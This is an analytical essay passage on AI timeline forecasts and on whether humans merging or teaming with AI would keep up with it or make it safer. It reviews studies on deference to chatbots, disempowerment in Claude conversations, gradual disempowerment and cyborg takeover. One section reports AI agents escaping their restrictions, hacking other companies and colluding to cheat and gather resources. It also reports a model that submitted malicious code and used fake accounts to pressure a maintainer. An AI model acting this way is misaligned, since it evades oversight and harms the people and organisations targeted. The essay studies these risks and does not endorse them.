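Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew a stronger conclusion in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent within that year. They define a "superhuman AI researcher" as AI so good that a company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now expect it in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

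Their largest single reason was METR's assessment, from which they derived the speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. That put reality five months ahead of their own scenario. They then tried several ways of projecting the date:

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their main model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |
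| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent, because they all rely on data from a single company and two rely on METR's conclusions or its view of the recent trend. Lifland and colleagues concede that they don't know why their main model went wrong. Three months earlier, even in its most aggressive version, the chance of a speed-up this large was less than 4 per cent.

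The group has changed its forecasts several times in a year. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the group's original scenario, and later raised the figure to 75 per cent.

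Most other forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. AI experts expected slower progress, and "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting world events, were further off. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When they predicted something within six months, it tended to take six to 18 months.

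Expert surveys therefore deserve some caution, especially because they go out of date quickly. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. On average, they gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no firm view.

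Responses to METR's report, collected in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also vary. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and many others remain sceptical. An intelligence explosion in 2027 is a serious possibility, but the case for a particular year depends on a trend that is about a year old and on evidence that outsiders can't see.

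### Whether people get the gains as fast as AI does

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human ability comes from technology and is not fixed by biology. People today can do vastly more than people could ten thousand years ago, with much the same brains. AI is also technology, so better AI should raise human ability too. They therefore reject the idea that AI will surpass a fixed human level.

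They made this testable by predicting that AI would not forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained people, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. A fair test should compare AI with people who have tools, as this one does, although simple tools are a lower standard than the best current AI.

Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan went further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to rearrange the machines, the buildings and the work.

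This is a good argument about when AI will change the economy, but it supports the blending argument less, because slow organisations hold back the people in them more than they hold back AI research. When a company finishes training a better model, it can switch all its research agents to that model the same day. People outside the company have to wait for a release, learn what the model is good for and change how they work. As Mowshowitz notes, companies' internal models are ahead of the ones they sell.

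AI development has its own delays, since a new model can take months to train and each experiment needs chips. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones. AI has advanced quickly in mathematics, where a program can confirm a proof, but in Epoch AI's test of everyday research no model met the standard expected of employees. It will be more difficult for AI to improve itself where results are hard to check, and people will have more time to adapt.

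Suppose, though, that Ana gets each new model the moment it exists. Her current model finds 90 of the 100 faults in a program. She catches half of those it misses, so together they find 95. Her next model finds 98. She still catches half of the rest, so their total rises to 99. Ana can now do more than ever, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect. But her contribution has fallen from five faults to one, and the new model alone finds more than she and the old model found together.

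Both sides are partly right. Better AI makes people more capable, and can do so immediately. But to keep contributing as much as before, Ana would have to get better at finding the faults that remain, and she can't download that skill. Professional Go players improved by studying AI, but it took years, and the programs moved further ahead in that time.

### Overtaken without a sharp break

AI can overtake people without an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's equivalence and extension premises are enough to reach AI that is more intelligent than any human, and only the further step to superintelligence needs the proportionality thesis. In his example of diminishing returns, an AI that began level with the most intelligent human would end up about 21 per cent ahead and then stop improving.

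AI could also leave people behind without doing its own research. Human researchers can keep improving it with more chips and better methods, as they did with chess engines. Those engines took 15 to 30 years to make their human partners unnecessary.

The feedback model gives a similar result when r is 0.7 and progress keeps slowing down. If the first doubling takes a year, the software still becomes 32 times better in about ten years, although the next doubling then takes more than four. Suppose each doubling halves the number of faults Ana's AI misses, and she keeps catching half of those. At first, of every hundred faults, she catches five that the AI missed. After a year she catches two or three, after four years fewer than one, and after ten years about one in every 600. The AI leaves her behind gradually. At some point in that decade, her employer would find that her reviews cost more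 than the faults she caught would have, probably sooner for a shopping website than for a pacemaker.

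## Whether blending with AI would make it less dangerous

Some people want to merge with AI because they are afraid of it. Sam Altman argued in 2017 that merging was humanity's best chance of surviving superintelligence, as Émile Torres (2026) recounts in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*. The reasoning is that if AI is part of us, there is no separate agent to overpower us, and its abilities serve human goals. That holds only if:

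- the person's goals direct the pair
- most people are included
- no capable AI runs on its own

Meeting the conditions for the extended mind would not guarantee any of these. Part of a person's mind can still ruin them, as a gambler's craving can.

### Accepting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how readily people let an AI answer for them. They used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

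In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles. About two-thirds could consult a chatbot secretly set up to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. People without the chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71 per cent when its answer was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong.

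When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its advice 80 per cent of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many of them would have given the same wrong answer without it. The fall from 46 to 32 per cent is a better measure. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, although about half of its advice was wrong.

People deferred to the chatbot less when they had a reason to check its answers. In another experiment, some people earned a small bonus for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for everyone else.

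Averaged over the chatbot's right and wrong answers, people who had it solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles, more than those without it. With the same level of trust, it would have helped them as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time.

But the claim that blending would make AI less dangerous depends on people noticing when an AI misleads them. If an AI's mistakes all favoured its maker, or some aim of its own, people who deferred this much would act on most of them. They may also be less likely to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that access to AI advice made people less willing to withhold an answer, even though the advice was usually wrong and accuracy was rewarded.

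### Whose goals the pair serves

These puzzles have right answers, so they can't show whether an AI changes what people want. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025.

They count someone as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, an AI might convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature, or draft a public comment that misstates their view.

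A small AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest for their potential to disempower the user. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort the user's beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 with this problem. At least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

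Actual harm was harder to detect. In about one conversation in 2,000, users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs and acted on them. In about one in 5,500, they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. Some wrote, "It wasn't me." These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following an AI's advice may never go back and say so.

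When the AI distorted users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing too readily with what they already suspected, and seldom by making something up. It also passed moral judgment on users' partners and relatives when asked. An AI can therefore lead people away from their goals even if it has none of its own.

Users gave a thumbs-up to the flagged conversations more often than to others, so users' satisfaction is poor evidence that they are in charge. Training an AI to maximise such ratings could make the problem worse.

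Anthropic was studying its own product and used its own AI to do the rating. The larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is a lenient test because the scale had only four levels. Even so, the results suggest that severe problems are rare in ordinary use and concentrated in personal decisions.

### Losing influence while feeling helped

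*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without any AI seizing it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they can't run without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, people lose the influence that comes from being needed.

People could lose control to AI through many small handovers, each of which makes sense at the time. Kulveit and colleagues, quoted in Landymore's *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (2026), write that the process "does not need to emerge from a deliberate scheme". For example, a firm that keeps people involved in its decisions may lose customers to a faster firm that doesn't.

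A town council might use AI to draft its budget. In the first year, councillors rewrite half of it. As the drafts improve and the councillors get busier, they change less, until they edit only a few lines before voting. They feel better supported than ever, but the budget would be almost the same without them. They might not notice this until they want something very different and find that nobody on the council knows how to draw up a budget.

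Blending could be a stage in this process. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams do better work but express human values less faithfully, the economy could drift away from what people want even though every team still has a person in it.

The argument is about incentives, and nobody has measured the whole process. Voters could require humans to make the decisions in courts or councils, as game organisers protect human players. Such rules would be harder to establish between rival countries, since each would fear falling behind.

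### Mutual regulation

In *Position: AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) accept that AI is becoming part of how people think and conclude that safety has to be designed into the partnership. They argue that person and AI should regulate each other, and that it is a mistake to treat AI only as an outside agent that people must constrain. The person would set goals, interpret the context and make value judgements, while the AI would find patterns, combine information and explore alternatives.

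For this to work, the AI would have to show where its information came from and how uncertain it was, let users compare sources, and prompt them to check when the stakes were high. Users would also need to see what the AI was paying attention to. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring the partnership partly by how far people's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions.

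The bonus experiment supports the general idea that good design can make people check more. But showing sources can backfire, as when citations made dermatologists more willing to accept wrong answers. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested their framework, that it may not apply to AI agents working over long periods, and that people who know little about AI could become more dependent than others.

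They argue that ordinary human supervision breaks down when agents carry out long, multi-step tasks. Mutual regulation seems to have the same problem, because someone who can't follow an agent's work well enough to supervise it will also struggle to regulate it as a partner.

### Dangerous partnerships

If the person stays fully in charge, the AI serves human goals, but they are one person's goals and may include harming others.

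In *Cyborg Takeover*, an essay they label "paranoid speculation", Soundar and alkjash (2026) argue that closely integrated human and AI systems, or cyborgs, will probably become dangerously capable before AI alone does. They think safety measures designed for AI alone will not be enough, and that few people are working on the problem. Even if AI research stopped, cyborgs could keep improving as more people adopted AI and found better ways to work with it.

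Their main example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They were surprised that Alpöge and Claude proved it before OpenAI did, because mathematicians generally regard ChatGPT as stronger at research. One website lists about four times as many results for ChatGPT as for Claude.

This example is thin evidence for a claim about takeover. It is a single case, and the pair used a different company's model from the AI working alone. Proving a theorem is also very different from seizing power. But part of the argument doesn't depend on the example. During a cyborg period, the most dangerous actor could well be a team of a human and an AI, and making the AI more obedient to its user would not help if the danger came from the user.

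Wide access might protect people, because potential victims would have powerful AI partners too. Basic access is already wide, with OpenAI reporting 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, but access to the strongest systems is narrower. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Restricting such a model makes misuse less likely but leaves fewer people able to match those who have it. Blending can't provide safety if safety requires both restricted access and equal partners for everyone.

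### AI without a partner

Some capable AI already acts without anyone directing it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI broke out of their restrictions in May 2026, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. The model had internet access and its cybersecurity safeguards were off, so the test doesn't show how often this would happen in normal use.

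Yudkowsky and Soares believe superhuman AI would kill everyone. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, agrees that the incidents are serious but doubts that they foreshadow AI overthrowing governments by military force. He thinks poorly controlled AI, especially in military hands, is a more immediate danger. Even if he is right, the claim that blending with AI would make it less dangerous is doubtful, because other people's friendly AI partners do not help a company hacked by an agent.

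Blending with AI could reduce the danger by helping people defend themselves against AI acting alone. This would work for as long as people working with AI remained the stronger side. Once they lost that lead, as teams of humans and computers did in chess, any defence would depend on other AI systems.

### Whether the person survives the merger

Unlike a phone, the more ambitious forms of merging with AI would replace parts of the brain. In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider asks whether someone who replaced enough of their mind would still exist.

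Someone who merged completely with AI might die and leave behind a system with their memories. Many enthusiasts assume that a person is a pattern of information and so survives wherever the pattern does. But Schneider points out that a computer could run a copy of someone's pattern while the original was still alive. The two would be different people, so having the same pattern can't be enough for survival. She adds that nobody knows whether a silicon replacement for brain tissue would be conscious.

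Chalmers offers a more hopeful argument in *The Singularity*. Suppose surgeons replaced 1 per cent of a man's brain every month with circuits that did exactly the same job. It is hard to believe that any one operation would kill him, so he would apparently survive all hundred. But arguments from small steps can mislead. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, yet removing grains one at a time eventually does.

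The circuits in Chalmers's example also preserve how the man thinks, while merging is meant to make people think far better. A modest enhancement would probably preserve the person but do little to help them keep up with superintelligence. If the biological part were only a billionth of the whole, the result might keep up, but it would be much less clear who had survived, so Schneider's question becomes more serious the better the merger works.

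### Torres's objection and the defenders' reply

Émile Torres objects to the politics of merging as well as the metaphysics. Torres asks who would own the computers that ran digital minds and who would be allowed to join them, and predicts that billionaires would keep everyone else out. Digital minds would have no bodies, would not age and could share memories, so on this view they would amount to a new species, and merging would replace humanity rather than save it.

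The prediction about billionaires is largely a judgement about their motives, and consumer AI has so far spread widely. Torres's strongest objections also concern uploading minds to computers, and apply less to people who keep their bodies and use better tools. But ownership matters in any merger that depends on a company's machines, because a company that can change or switch off part of someone's mind has great power over them.

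The best reply is to defend slower and more widely shared enhancement. Hughes (2026) does this in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, a response to the bioethicist Nick Agar, who warned in 2010 that radically enhanced people would become a hostile overclass. Hughes considers this warning a weak argument against gradual, democratic enhancement but a strong one against building completely alien machine minds. A power that people couldn't understand would rule them even if it were benevolent.

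A researcher who resigned from OpenAI in December to work on "coevolution" takes a similar position. In posts quoted in *Coevolution* (Huffman, 2026), the researcher expects the current course to end with people living under machines as if in a zoo. The researcher proposes slowing the development of the most advanced AI and first using brain technology to make people more intelligent, so that they can make a better-informed decision about whether to let AI improve itself. Huffman is sceptical.

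This version of merging answers several of Torres's objections, but only by giving up the idea that blending would make AI safe while it develops at its present pace. Most of the protection would come from the slowdown, which might have to last a long time, since no brain implant now in trials is designed to make a healthy person more intelligent.
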